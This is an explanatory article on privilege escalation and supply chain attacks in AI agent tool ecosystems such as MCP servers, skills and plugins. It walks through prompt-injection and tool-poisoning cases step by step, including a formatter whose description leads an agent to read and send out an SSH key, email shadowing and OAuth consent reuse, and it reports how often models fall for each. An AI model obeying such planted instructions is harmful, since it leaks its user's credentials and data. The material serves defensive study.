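# Privilege escalation and supply chain attacks in the tool ecosystems of AI agents

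## What is an agent tool, and what does installing one allow?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that the model can take actions and respond to their results, as well as write text. This program is called the agent software, and examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenClaw. Most agent software can read files and run commands from the start. People install add-ons, generally called tools, for more specialised work such as querying a company database or filling in PDF forms. The three kinds of tools are MCP servers, skills and plugins.

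People who install agent tools usually don't know who wrote them. A developer can find a tool in a public index and install it with a one-line command, and the agent can use it a minute later. This convenience exposes users to two old security problems. In a supply chain attack, an attacker reaches victims through software the victims choose to install. In privilege escalation, a program obtains or uses authority beyond what its user granted or its task needs.

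### How an agent calls a tool

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or contact a website itself, so the agent software does that for it. The model's only input at any moment is its context, the text that the software assembles and passes to it, including standing instructions, the user's request and the conversation so far.

Take a small tool that tidies Markdown, a plain-text format in which programmers write documentation. Suppose its author offers it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from late 2024 for connecting models to outside programs. To learn what the tool can do, the agent software sends it a request named `tools/list`. The core of the reply might be:

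```json
{
  "tools": [
    {
      "name": "format_markdown",
      "description": "Tidy a Markdown document: wrap long lines, align tables.",
      "inputSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": { "text": { "type": "string" } },
        "required": ["text"]
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The `inputSchema` entry defines the arguments that the function takes, here a single string. The agent software copies the name, description and schema into the model's context. When the user asks the agent to tidy a README file, the model outputs structured text that names `format_markdown` and supplies the document as the argument. The software recognises this text as a call and sends the tool a `tools/call` request. The tool returns a result, usually text. The software adds the result to the context, and the model either answers the user or makes another call.

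The model therefore selects a tool largely based on its author's description. *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification of 28 July 2026, calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them without the user naming them. It also recommends ("SHOULD") that a human be able to refuse any call and that agent software show confirmation prompts, but software can omit both safeguards and still conform to the specification.

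Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) explain in *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security, that every interaction between the model and a tool passes through the agent software, so that software is the natural place to enforce a policy. They also judge human approval to be the main defence in current practice, and often the only one.

A model can't reliably separate the user's request from a tool's description or a tool's result, because all three arrive as text in its context, and it may act on an instruction in any of them. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. For example, a web page might contain a line asking the reader to email some files to a stranger, and an agent that was only meant to summarise the page might send them. Documents, emails and tool results can also carry such text. When a tool's own description carries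 it, security researchers call this tool poisoning.

### MCP servers, skills and plugins

An MCP server is a program that offers functions to agents through the protocol. Despite the name, it often runs on the user's own machine. In the local arrangement, which Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) defines, the agent software launches the server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it, one per line, over the subprocess's standard input and output. The other standard transport in Model Context Protocol (2026) suits remote servers, which run on someone else's computer. The agent software sends each message to a web address as an HTTP request.

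Local and remote servers pose quite different security risks. A local server is third-party code running under the user's account. A remote server has no direct access to the user's disk, but it receives what the agent sends it and can act on other services with any credentials the user has given it.

MCP is now widely used. In announcing its July release, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits, although download counts include automated builds and repeat installs. Remote servers can be counted more directly. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, cites a scan by the company Censys that found 12,520 MCP services exposed to the public internet in late April, and adds that the protocol requires no authentication by default. Anyone could reach these services, but some of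 them restrict who can use them.

A skill is simpler: a folder with a file named SKILL.md, and often some scripts. The Markdown formatter, rewritten as a skill, could have a SKILL.md as short as this:

```markdown
---
name: markdown-tidy
description: Wraps long lines and aligns tables in Markdown files.
  Use when the user wants documentation cleaned up.
---
Run scripts/tidy.py on the file. Show the user what changed.
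```

The Agent Skills *Specification*, which defines the format, describes how agents load a skill in stages. At start-up, the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill into its context. It loads the body of SKILL.md only when it judges that a task matches the description, and the scripts and reference files only when they are needed. An experimental field, `allowed-tools`, lets the skill's author list actions that the agent may take without asking, though support for it varies between products.

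A skill doesn't need its own server process. When the skill's instructions call for a script, the agent runs it through the agent's own shell. The agent may also carry out instructions that no script in the folder covers.

A plugin is a package for one agent product. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, *Plugins overview*, describes a directory that can bundle skills, MCP servers, definitions of helper agents, and hooks. A hook is a command that Claude Code runs at a fixed point, such as after every edit. The model does not choose to run it, so a hook can act even if no task ever calls for the plugin. An enabled plugin's MCP servers run during every session, and the names and descriptions of its skills are in the context on every turn unless the plugin's author has reserved those skills for the user to invoke. Anthropic states that "what the plugin runs, it runs as you," meaning with the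 user's own permissions.

### Where tools come from

Tool registries are all modeled on the package registry, a public store from which programmers download ready-made code by name. Examples include npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python, and Docker Hub for packaged applications. Almost anyone can publish to them, and installing one package commonly installs many others that the programmer never looked at.

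Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and PulseMCP back the official MCP Registry, which is still in preview. It hosts no code. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, each entry points to a package on npm, PyPI or a similar package registry, or to the address of a remote server. A publisher must prove control of a GitHub account or web domain, which then becomes part of the server's name. This check links a server to its publisher but does not verify what the code does. The MCP Registry's maintainers leave security scanning to the package registries and to the marketplaces that reuse its entries.

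ClawHub is the public registry for OpenClaw's skills and plugins. OpenClaw's *ClawHub* describes it as open by default: anyone with a sufficiently old GitHub account may upload, and automated checks run on what they publish. In May 2026 ClawHub set the minimum account age at one week. The web-hosting company Vercel runs another directory, skills.sh. In Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory*, the install command takes the name of a GitHub owner and repository, and the installed skill can work with Claude Code, Cursor, Codex, GitHub Copilot and many other agents. Claude Code plugins are distributed through separate marketplaces rather than a single store. A marketplace is a catalogue file in a repository or directory, and a company or a private individual can make one. Anthropic reserves some marketplace names for its own official and community catalogues, and treats all other marketplaces as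 third-party.

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, June 2026), a benchmark of malicious skills, reports over 64,000 skills on ClawHub and over 1.6 million on another index, SkillsMP. It also cites a rise in daily submissions on the major platforms from under 50 to over 500 within weeks. The totals count listings, and many of the 1.6 million may have no users, since a skill can be a single page of text that takes almost no effort to write.

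### Supply chain attacks before agents

Attackers were exploiting package registries long before agents existed. Guo and colleagues analyze one example, a PyPI package named pyconau-funtimes. Python packages of this type include a file, `setup.py`, that runs during installation. In this package, the file connected a command shell to the attacker's machine, which let the attacker run commands on the victim's computer even if the victim installed the package and never used it.

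Gaire and colleagues describe how npm and PyPI grew by being open, and how malicious packages then pushed their operators towards signing, publisher verification and reputation systems. Tool registries are beginning the same process and face the same attackers. Guo and colleagues found a malicious skill, presented as a calculator, whose code was functionally identical to that of pyconau-funtimes apart from the address it connected to. The author had moved the code from the installer to one of the skill's scripts, where it would run when an agent used the skill.

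Registries have dealt with copied malware before, but they have less experience with tools that carry instructions as well as code. A conventional package does harm when its code executes, whereas a skill can do harm through a paragraph of English, because the agent reads the paragraph and can carry it out in a shell. Guo and colleagues describe a skill whose SKILL.md named a false prerequisite for the agent to download and run. The prerequisite was a malicious program stored outside the skill.

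A tool also runs inside, or right beside, a process that already holds the user's access. Unit 42, the research group of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, argues that installing a skill gives it complete control over the agent's identity, including its logged-in sessions, because nothing isolates the skill's logic from the agent's authority. This is too strong as a general rule, since some agent software asks before it runs a command or confines commands to a restricted area. The firm also overstates the contrast with older packages, because a PyPI package on a programmer's laptop normally runs under the programmer's account too. But an agent brings together a shell, connected accounts and permissions that the user has already granted, all in active use. Even a tool with no code on the machine, such as a remote server or a text-only skill, can reach them through the model, a route that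 an ordinary package doesn't have.

### Authority, and a formatter on a developer's laptop

A program's authority is the set of actions it can perform through the files it can open, the credentials it can use and the network addresses it can reach, regardless of its purpose. On a typical laptop, the operating system assigns file access by user account, so a program can read nearly everything that the person who started it can read.

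Much of the rest of a program's authority comes from tokens. A token is a credential string that lets its holder use a service within a stated scope. With the common kind of token, the service checks only the string, not who is using it, so a thief with a copy can use it as the owner could until it expires or someone revokes it. A stolen token can do more harm if its scope is broad. The Model Context Protocol project's security guidance warns against tokens that cover all files, all databases and administration at once. Agent software can end up with such a token when it requests every scope a server offers.

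The standard remedy is least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the authority its task requires. The same guidance also recommends that agent software launch local servers in a sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network, and let the user grant more access where a tool needs it. Kapner (2026), in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, an article for the software company Red Hat, found that the Claude Code plugin marketplace had no runtime sandboxing, code signing or central vetting. According to Kapner, an installed plugin has full access to the terminal, local files and environment variables.

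The Markdown formatter shows how wide the gap can be. A developer uses a coding agent on a work laptop and installs the formatter from a registry to clean up some documentation. The laptop holds three things that have nothing to do with Markdown:

- an SSH key, a small file that lets its holder log in to the company's servers;
- a GitHub token, saved in a configuration file, that can read and change the company's private code;
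- a browser, logged in to the developer's email and to the company's cloud account, which the agent can operate.

The formatter needs only to receive one document and return one. If it is a local MCP server with no sandbox, it can open the key file and the configuration file directly. If it is a skill, it can include instructions for the agent to open those files, or scripts that open them when the agent runs the scripts. A remote server receives only the documents that the agent sends, but its replies go into the context of an agent that can read the key and use the browser. A plugin may combine several of these and add a hook that runs after every edit.

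Confirmation prompts help in some of these cases, but the developer may overestimate their protection. When a skill's text leads the agent to open the key file, the agent software can show that command and wait for an answer. A local server is harder to monitor. If the developer approves a call to `format_markdown` with a README as its argument, the prompt shows that call, but the agent software can't observe what else the server's process does while handling it.

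## How does a tool come to use more authority than the user meant to give?

Security researchers use "privilege escalation" in two senses. When a Markdown formatter reads the developer's SSH key, only one of them applies.

The older sense of privilege escalation comes from computers that many people share. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of it on Linux and Unix. In both, a user with few rights exploits a bug to gain rights that nobody granted. In one, the user reaches another user's files, and in the other, the user becomes root, the administrator who can do anything on the machine.

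Ji and colleagues propose a broader definition of privilege escalation for agents. If *T*(*q*) is the smallest set of actions that would fulfil a user's request *q*, the agent escalates its privileges whenever it takes an action outside *T*(*q*), even if it has every permission the action requires. The arguments of a call count as part of the action, so emailing the requested report to the wrong person is also an escalation.

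AIR's *Plugin4Shell* (2026), a report from a company that sells protection for agent add-ons, says a malicious plugin "does not need to escalate anything" because it already has the access of the employee who runs the agent. That is correct in the older sense of escalation, since the operating system lets the formatter open any file the developer's account may read, including the key file. Under Ji and colleagues' definition, opening the key file is an escalation because tidying a document doesn't require an SSH key.

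Escalation beyond the grant means that an enforced boundary failed, and someone can usually patch the bug responsible. Escalation beyond the task is closer to what the developer would complain about, but software can't easily detect it. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the minimal set is "oracle-defined" and often unknown in advance. For example, nobody has a list of the actions that "clean up the documentation" requires. Taken literally, their definition also covers an agent that looks in an unnecessary folder while searching for the README. They also assume that tools come from a trusted developer kit, so their model fits an agent misled by text better than a formatter whose own code steals the key.

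### Inheriting the user's account

The simplest way for a tool to gain excess authority is to inherit it from the user, which requires no trick. A local MCP server runs under the developer's account, so an attacker who wants the SSH key or the GitHub token has little reason to try for root.

The harm can begin before the agent calls any tool. A local server's configuration includes the command that starts it, and Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that an attacker can add commands there. Agent software that offers one-click installation must therefore show the user the exact command in full and wait for approval. A careful user could then spot an added command, but not malicious code inside a package, because the command to download and start a package looks the same whether or not the package is malicious.

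### The confused deputy

A non-malicious program can also misuse its authority if someone who lacks that authority can influence what it does. Norm Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file for the compiler to write debugging output to. Tymshare also wanted the compiler to record in a statistics file, (SYSX)STAT, which language features people used, so it gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

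The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. A user learned the name and supplied it as the file for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers and rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write debugging output to SYSX, but some people may have legitimate reasons to send it there. It could reject the filename (SYSX)BILL, but the programmers would have to change the compiler whenever someone added another sensitive file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its author wrote it, and became wrong only when Tymshare added the licence.

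According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", the user who started it and the licence, and could not specify which one it was using to open a given file. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two, but some of its applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user without access to the billing records would have no capability for them to give.

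The same idea applies to the formatter from the registry, whose function takes the text of a document. If it took a file name instead and opened the file under its own authority, anyone who could influence the name could choose which file it read. Passing the text prevents this, but a local server with malicious code could still open files on its own, because it runs with the full permissions of the developer's account. Capabilities protect against that only where programs have no access beyond the capabilities they are given.

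Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, state the problem as a condition. Let *R* be the set of permissions in a system, written as pairs: (*a*, *b*) is in *R* if *a* may access *b*. A confused deputy attack occurs when an agent accesses a target and

- (user, target) ∉ *R*: the user who started the task may not access the target;
- (agent, target) ∈ *R*: the agent may.

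In one example, an employee logs in to a company agent and asks it to show everyone's salary. The employee doesn't have permission to read the human resources database, but the agent does, because it also performs administrative tasks. If the agent runs the query, the employee receives data they could not have read directly. The employee is logged in under their own name and the agent's credential is valid, so a check on either identity would find nothing wrong.

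*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives a similar definition and adds causation: the deputy must use the privilege because of the user's request. In Hardy's compiler example, this definition correctly covers the overwriting of the billing file, but it also covers writing to the statistics file, which Tymshare intended. Users had no permission to write to (SYSX)STAT, but the compiler did, and it wrote there because a user had run it. Many useful programs do things for people, under controlled conditions, that those people can't do directly. The formal conditions therefore identify where a confused deputy could arise, but deciding whether one did also requires knowing whose authority should have governed the action. For the salary case, Siu and colleagues answer this in words, saying that the agent should have acted with the employee's permissions.

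The definitions also differ over prompt injection. Suppose the formatter returns a document containing a hidden instruction to read the SSH key. The developer is allowed to read that key, so Siu and colleagues' condition doesn't hold. They class such cases as indirect prompt injection, in which an unauthenticated source gives the instruction and the action doesn't serve the user's task. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) calls this a confused deputy: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The two definitions agree if the condition is applied to the formatter's author instead of the user, since the author can't read the key, but the agent can and does so because of the author's text.

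A tool can also be the deputy, using its own legitimate access on behalf of strangers. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) located 7,973 live remote servers and found that 40.55% offered their functions to callers with no credentials. Most of those they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one gave access to a company's customer database that its owner had meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

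### Passing a token to another service

Many remote MCP servers connect the agent to another service, such as a code host or a document store. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues could test in full, 81 worked this way. Such a server must decide whether to accept the agent software's requests, and it must also present its own credential to the service behind it.

In token passthrough, the agent software sends a token to the MCP server, which forwards it to the service without checking that the token was issued for the server. This is simple to build because the server needs no credentials of its own, but it removes the information that the service uses to control access. A token normally has an audience, the service that should accept it. If several services accept tokens without checking the audience, an attacker who breaks into one can use the tokens found there to access the others.

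*Security Best Practices* lists other problems. The server can't tell its callers apart if it can't read the tokens they send. The service's logs may show requests as coming from someone other than the server that forwarded them, which makes any later investigation harder. Someone with a stolen token can send it through the server to extract data.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the July specification, requires a server to reject any token not issued for it and to obtain a separate token for the service behind it. When the agent software requests a token, it must name the server where it will use the token. The issuer can then bind the token to that server, although some issuers don't support this.

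A separate token keeps the first one from being passed on, but it doesn't ensure that the server uses the second one for the right person. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem caller identity confusion. According to Zhou and colleagues' summary of the paper, MCP servers commonly keep an authorization and reuse it for later calls, whoever makes them, so after one person logs in, the next caller can act with that person's access. The salary case has the same problem, except that the access there comes from the administrative agent instead of a stored token.

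### Reusing an old consent

OAuth is the standard behind web pages that ask whether an app may access your account. The app sends the user's browser to the service, with an ID for the app and a callback address. The user approves, and the service sends the browser to the callback address with a one-time code, which the app exchanges for a token.

A server that stands between agents and a service complicates this exchange. The service may know the server under a single fixed ID, whichever agent software is asking, while the server lets new agent software register with it automatically. The Model Context Protocol guidance describes how an attacker can exploit the mismatch:

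1. The developer connects an agent to the service through the server and approves the request. The service leaves a cookie in the browser recording that this server has consent.
2. The attacker registers a program with the server and gives a callback address that the attacker controls.
3. The attacker sends the developer a link that starts a login for the attacker's program.
4. The developer clicks the link. The service recognises the server's ID, finds the cookie and skips the consent page.
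5. The server finishes the login and sends a code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can now use the service as the developer.

The developer consented only for their own agent. The attacker's program gains access that the developer never gave it, so this is privilege escalation in AIR's strict sense. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists it under both privilege escalation and confused deputy.

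The attack needs four conditions: a fixed ID, automatic registration, a consent cookie, and a server that doesn't request consent itself. The specification addresses the last by requiring the server to show its own consent page before forwarding anyone to the service. The page must identify the program, the access it requests, and the address that will receive the code. The server must record approval separately for each program. It must also reject any callback address that doesn't exactly match the registered one.

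Zhou and colleagues found that practice fell well short of these rules. All 119 servers had at least one flaw in their login process, and the study led to nine entries in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities. On 114 of the servers, anyone could register a program with any callback address, and 72 didn't show the user where the code would go. Since 81 of the servers stood in front of another service, at least 76 must have done so while also allowing unrestricted registration. Zhou and colleagues didn't test for the consent cookie, so the number open to this attack is unknown. Their sample also isn't representative, because they chose servers that advertised automatic registration and excluded hundreds that they couldn't reach or complete a login with, including many behind strict company access controls.

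### Broad and long-lived tokens

Even a non-malicious server with a correct login process can hold too much authority if its token grants broad access or lasts a long time. A thief could do little with a GitHub token that only allows reading one public repository and expires after an hour, but could do much more with the token on the developer's laptop.

Zhou and colleagues found that 29% of the live servers relied on static tokens or API keys, which people typically create by hand and leave in place. The July specification recommends short-lived access tokens where OAuth is in use. The Model Context Protocol guidance describes starting the agent software with a token for low-risk operations. The server then requests broader scope only when the agent first attempts something that needs it.

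Developers have practical reasons to request every permission at the start. Each later request interrupts the user, and an agent that stops halfway through a job to ask for permission is less useful. But according to the guidance, revoking a broad token disrupts every workflow that depends on it, so its owner may hesitate to revoke it when something looks wrong.

### Combining tools that are harmless alone

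Sometimes no single tool has excessive authority, but the agent's tools together do. Ji and colleagues describe the precedent on Android phones, where one app that can read the user's Gmail credentials passes them to a second app with internet access, which sends them out. The Android apps must cooperate, but an agent's tools need not be malicious or designed to work together, since the model carries data from one to the next as part of its normal work.

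*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) breaks the theft of private data into three steps: a tool brings in text from outside, a tool reads private data, and a tool sends that data out. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent for recent social media posts about a conference. One post contains an instruction addressed to AI assistants. The agent follows it, opens a configuration file that holds API keys, and emails the contents to the attacker. If the agent software runs tool calls without confirmation, the user sees only the posts they asked for.

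To find out how common the ingredients are, Zhao and colleagues collected 1,360 MCP servers offering 12,230 functions, and combined analysis by language models, trial runs and manual checks. They confirmed that 1,062 functions, or 8.7%, could perform at least one of the steps:

| What the function can do | Functions |
|---|---:|
| Only bring in outside text | 472 |
| Only read private data | 391 |
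| Only send data out | 180 |
| Two of the three | 17 |
| All three | 2 |

Over 98% of these functions could do just one step of the theft, so a reviewer who examines them one at a time will find almost none that could carry out all of it. But Zhao and colleagues tried the attack with ten sets of tools they had assembled, and it succeeded with nine. It also worked with five of the seven language models they tried and in all five agent programs. Models newer than these 2025 results may resist planted instructions better, but whichever model it uses, an agent that can read private files, take in strangers' text and send email, like the one on the developer's laptop, has all the authority the theft requires.

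### Why permission to call a tool is not enough

Agent software could stop many of these misuses after the model produces its output and before the tool runs. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined what three developer toolkits check at that point: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe.

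The study distinguishes capability gating, which decides which tools an agent can call, from per-call authorization, which decides whether a particular call may go ahead with its actual values and for the person concerned. ("Capability" here means an available function, not Hardy's kind of reference.) Checking a call against the tool's schema can't replace per-call authorization, because it can confirm that a payment's destination is a correctly formed account number but not that the money should go there.

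Mellafe Zuvic read specific versions of the public source code for LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit, looking for a rule-based check on the values in each call that would block the call if anything failed. All three had capability gating, but none had this check by default. LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool the model names and run it with the values the model supplies. Stripe's toolkit can limit the types of action and the scope of the key, but within those limits it forwards the model's choice of amount and customer. Developers can add human approval or their own checks in LangChain and LlamaIndex. The audit didn't cover Stripe's remote server, which may check more.

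In a test, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a prewritten model output containing a tool call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's in a simulated merchant system. LangChain ran the call, and a companion test gave the same result in LlamaIndex. Mellafe Zuvic then placed a program called ScopeGate in front of the tool. ScopeGate checks each call against operator-written rules that the model can't change, including a list of approved accounts and a spending limit. It blocked the identical call because the attacker's account wasn't on the list.

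In further tests, ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorized calls that an attacking model produced over 40 rounds. The model could see why ScopeGate had refused each attempt. ScopeGate also blocked all ten unauthorized payouts attempted by Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, and allowed all ten legitimate calls. However, ScopeGate's author also designed these tests, and ten legitimate calls are too few to show how often it would block real work. For instance, a payment to a genuine new supplier would fail until someone added the account.

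The missing check matters more if models often attempt bad tool calls. In related tests of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic presented the malicious action as a necessary part of the user's task. The twelve cheaper models, suited to high-volume work, attempted it in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for the fifteen flagship models. Individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. The tests counted attempts in a sandbox, using one author's scenarios, so they don't predict how often attacks succeed in real deployments.

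Checking the values still doesn't establish who the agent is acting for. Suppose a human resources manager and an intern use the same company agent, and each asks for the salary list. The agent calls the same permitted tool with the same values and the same token, but only the manager should get an answer. ScopeGate's published procedure would treat the two calls alike unless the operator wrote separate rules for each person. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) traces the difficulty to the number of parties involved. The person who asks, the model that chooses the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be separate. A valid token shows that the agent may connect, but authorizing the request also requires knowing which person delegated the task and what that person is entitled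 to.

Even that would not protect the SSH key, because the developer is entitled to read it. If a line in the formatter's output prompts the agent to open the key file, the action would still pass a check on the developer's identity and permissions. Surapani and colleagues therefore argue that the decision also needs a record of where the text that led to the action came from. Siu and colleagues' framework includes the same requirement, as a function that identifies which inputs the agent treated as instructions. They present it as an ideal that real systems can only approximate, since the model's output doesn't show which part of its context produced a tool call.

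## How can the text that describes a tool control the agent?

A tool's description is meant to influence the model, and many legitimate descriptions contain instructions, such as a note to use a different function for large files. An attacker can add an instruction to the description, and the model may follow it too, because it reads the description in the same context as the user's request.

The user is unlikely to notice, because agent software often shows only a tool's name or a short summary. The term "tool poisoning" comes from *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) by Invariant Labs, a company that sells security software for agents. Its researchers connected Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions to first read an SSH key and a file of credentials, then pass their contents in an extra argument. The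 agent did so. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but even the expanded prompt didn't show the key inside the argument.

### From a description to a leaked file

Suppose the Markdown formatter's description includes a false rule: before editing any file, the agent must read a certain key file and report what it contains. The leak could then happen as follows:

1. The developer connects the formatter. The agent software requests its list of functions and copies the description, with the false rule, into the model's context.
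2. Later, the developer asks the agent to fix a typo in a Python file, which has nothing to do with Markdown.
3. The model takes the rule for normal procedure and calls the agent's own file-reading function, which can open the key.
4. The model calls another tool, one that can reach the internet, and sends the contents to the attacker.
5. The agent fixes the typo and tells the developer that it has finished.

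The leak happened without any call to `format_markdown`. The formatter only had to return its list of functions, so sandboxing its process would not have helped. A confirmation prompt at step 3 or 4 could still stop the leak if the developer reads it and questions why fixing a typo requires a key file.

### Schemas, results and other tools' behaviour

The tool's description is the most obvious place to plant an instruction, but the model also reads other text from the tool. Each parameter in a schema can have its own description, which the model uses to fill in the argument. An attacker can therefore give a parameter a harmless name and use its description to request data that the function doesn't need.

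Developers also create similar vulnerabilities by accident. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) lists two common mistakes. One is writing policy into a tool's description, such as where to send every message, which accustoms agents to following instructions in descriptions. The other is accepting any text for a sensitive value, such as a recipient or web address, which lets a misled agent put the attacker's address in the tool call.

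A tool's results can also carry instructions, though the model sees them only after it calls the tool. Results help the attacker because they are the newest text in the context when the model decides what to do next, while a description may have been there since the session began, among dozens of others. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested this difference by moving instructions written for tool results into tool descriptions. With the small model Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, the moved instructions succeeded in 0.1% of cases, compared with 41.8% for text written as a description. The paper attributes the gap to a missing trigger, since a bare command in a description gives the model no occasion to act on it.

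In shadowing, one tool's description changes how the agent uses another tool. Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server that sent email and a malicious one that had a tool for adding numbers. The malicious tool's description claimed that all email had to go to a certain address for technical reasons. When the user asked the agent to email a named recipient, it sent the message to the attacker instead. The log contained a call to the trusted email tool and none to the malicious server. To detect the redirection, an investigator would have to compare the recipient in the call with the one in the user's request.

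Gaire and colleagues use "shadowing" in a second sense, for servers that imitate trusted ones. Imitation can be as simple as reusing a function's name. Agent products handle such clashes differently. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that when two skills have the same name, OpenClaw keeps the one it loads last, while the coding agent Goose keeps the first.

In preference manipulation, a tool's author writes its description so that the agent picks it over competing tools, which requires no hidden command. The agent then gives the tool whatever the user wanted processed. *SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier attacks that borrow techniques from advertising, and others that use a search algorithm to find wording that makes an agent call a tool whatever the user asks. *ToolHijacker*, summarised in *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), optimises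 the whole description so that the agent selects the tool.

This kind of manipulation is hard to define as an attack, because every honest author also wants agents to choose their tool. It seems to be getting somewhat less effective. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) examined tools that web pages offer to agents and compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across the five conditions that relied on a tool's wording, the older models called the malicious tool in an average of 0% to 74% of trials, and the newer ones in 0% to 59%. The newer models did no better in two of the five conditions.

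### How often poisoned descriptions work

*MCPTox* was the first large test of tool poisoning. Wang and colleagues used language models to help write 1,348 malicious cases based on 353 real tools from 45 working MCP servers, and checked each case by hand. Every case paired an ordinary request with a poisoned tool that the agent never needed to call. An attack succeeded if the model produced a call to one of the server's legitimate tools that would carry out the attacker's instructions.

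Across 20 model configurations, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, with a high of 72.8% against OpenAI's o1-mini. The most successful type, at 46.7%, changed an argument in a call the user had asked for, such as the recipient of an email. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused outright most often, but in under 3% of cases. More capable models were often more vulnerable, and turning on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode raised the attacks' success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%. Wang and colleagues concluded that the attack exploits a model's skill at following instructions.

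The newer results no longer fit that pattern. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in July 2026. They tested each model through eleven developer toolkits for building agents, and through OpenAI's programming interface with no toolkit around it. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they let the tools run, planted a secret file, and set up a server to record anything that reached the attacker's address. The overall success rate was 22.9%, but models differed enormously:

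| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models did far better than its older ones, while Mistral's newer large model did worse than its predecessor. Neither age nor size explains the results, and Shaikh and Montaruli suspect the main cause is how much each company has invested in training against such attacks. Results from smaller studies fall in the same range. Hao and Tan, for instance, found that tool poisoning succeeded in 22.6% of their runs with four models.

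The attacks counted as successes did different degrees of harm. Of the 2,113 successful attacks, 742 reached the attacker's address and 255 delivered the secret. Much of this difference comes from the test's design, because in about half of the successes the agent called a function on the malicious server that recorded the call but forwarded nothing. The 0.4% figure for Claude Fable 5 excludes runs in which a content filter stopped the request before the model produced any output.

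Attack success rates from different tests are hard to compare. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in *MCPTox* and 3.6% of the time in the July study. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how well each model performed without an attack, so a model that rarely managed to call any tool would also look resistant.

Most of these tests are short, which may exaggerate the danger of simple attacks. In the *SEAL* experiments, Zhou and colleagues gave agents a 20-round task and a poisoned tool whose description named a condition for calling it. The condition appeared in a different round each time. Qwen2.5-7B never responded to it, and the larger Qwen2.5-72B responded only in early rounds. When the researchers started the smaller model's reasoning with a few words that mentioned the condition, it called the malicious tool about 90% of the time in every round, so it had earlier failed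 to notice the condition rather than resisted it. Zhou and colleagues then built an automated method for finding text that makes a model produce those words itself. Such methods may produce more effective attacks than the hand-written ones in most benchmarks, although the models tested here are old and small.

### Instruction levels

Model developers' main defence against planted instructions is to rank text by its source. The agent software labels each part of the context with a role, and the developer trains the model to give some roles priority. OpenAI has five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, reduce the schemes of several companies to three levels:

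- the system level, for standing instructions from the agent's maker or operator;
- the user level, for requests from the person using the agent;
- the tool level, for whatever tools return, including web pages and the contents of files.

A model trained this way should follow a user's request to delete a file but not the same request from a web page. The ranking works only if the label matches the real source, and the model can't check that.

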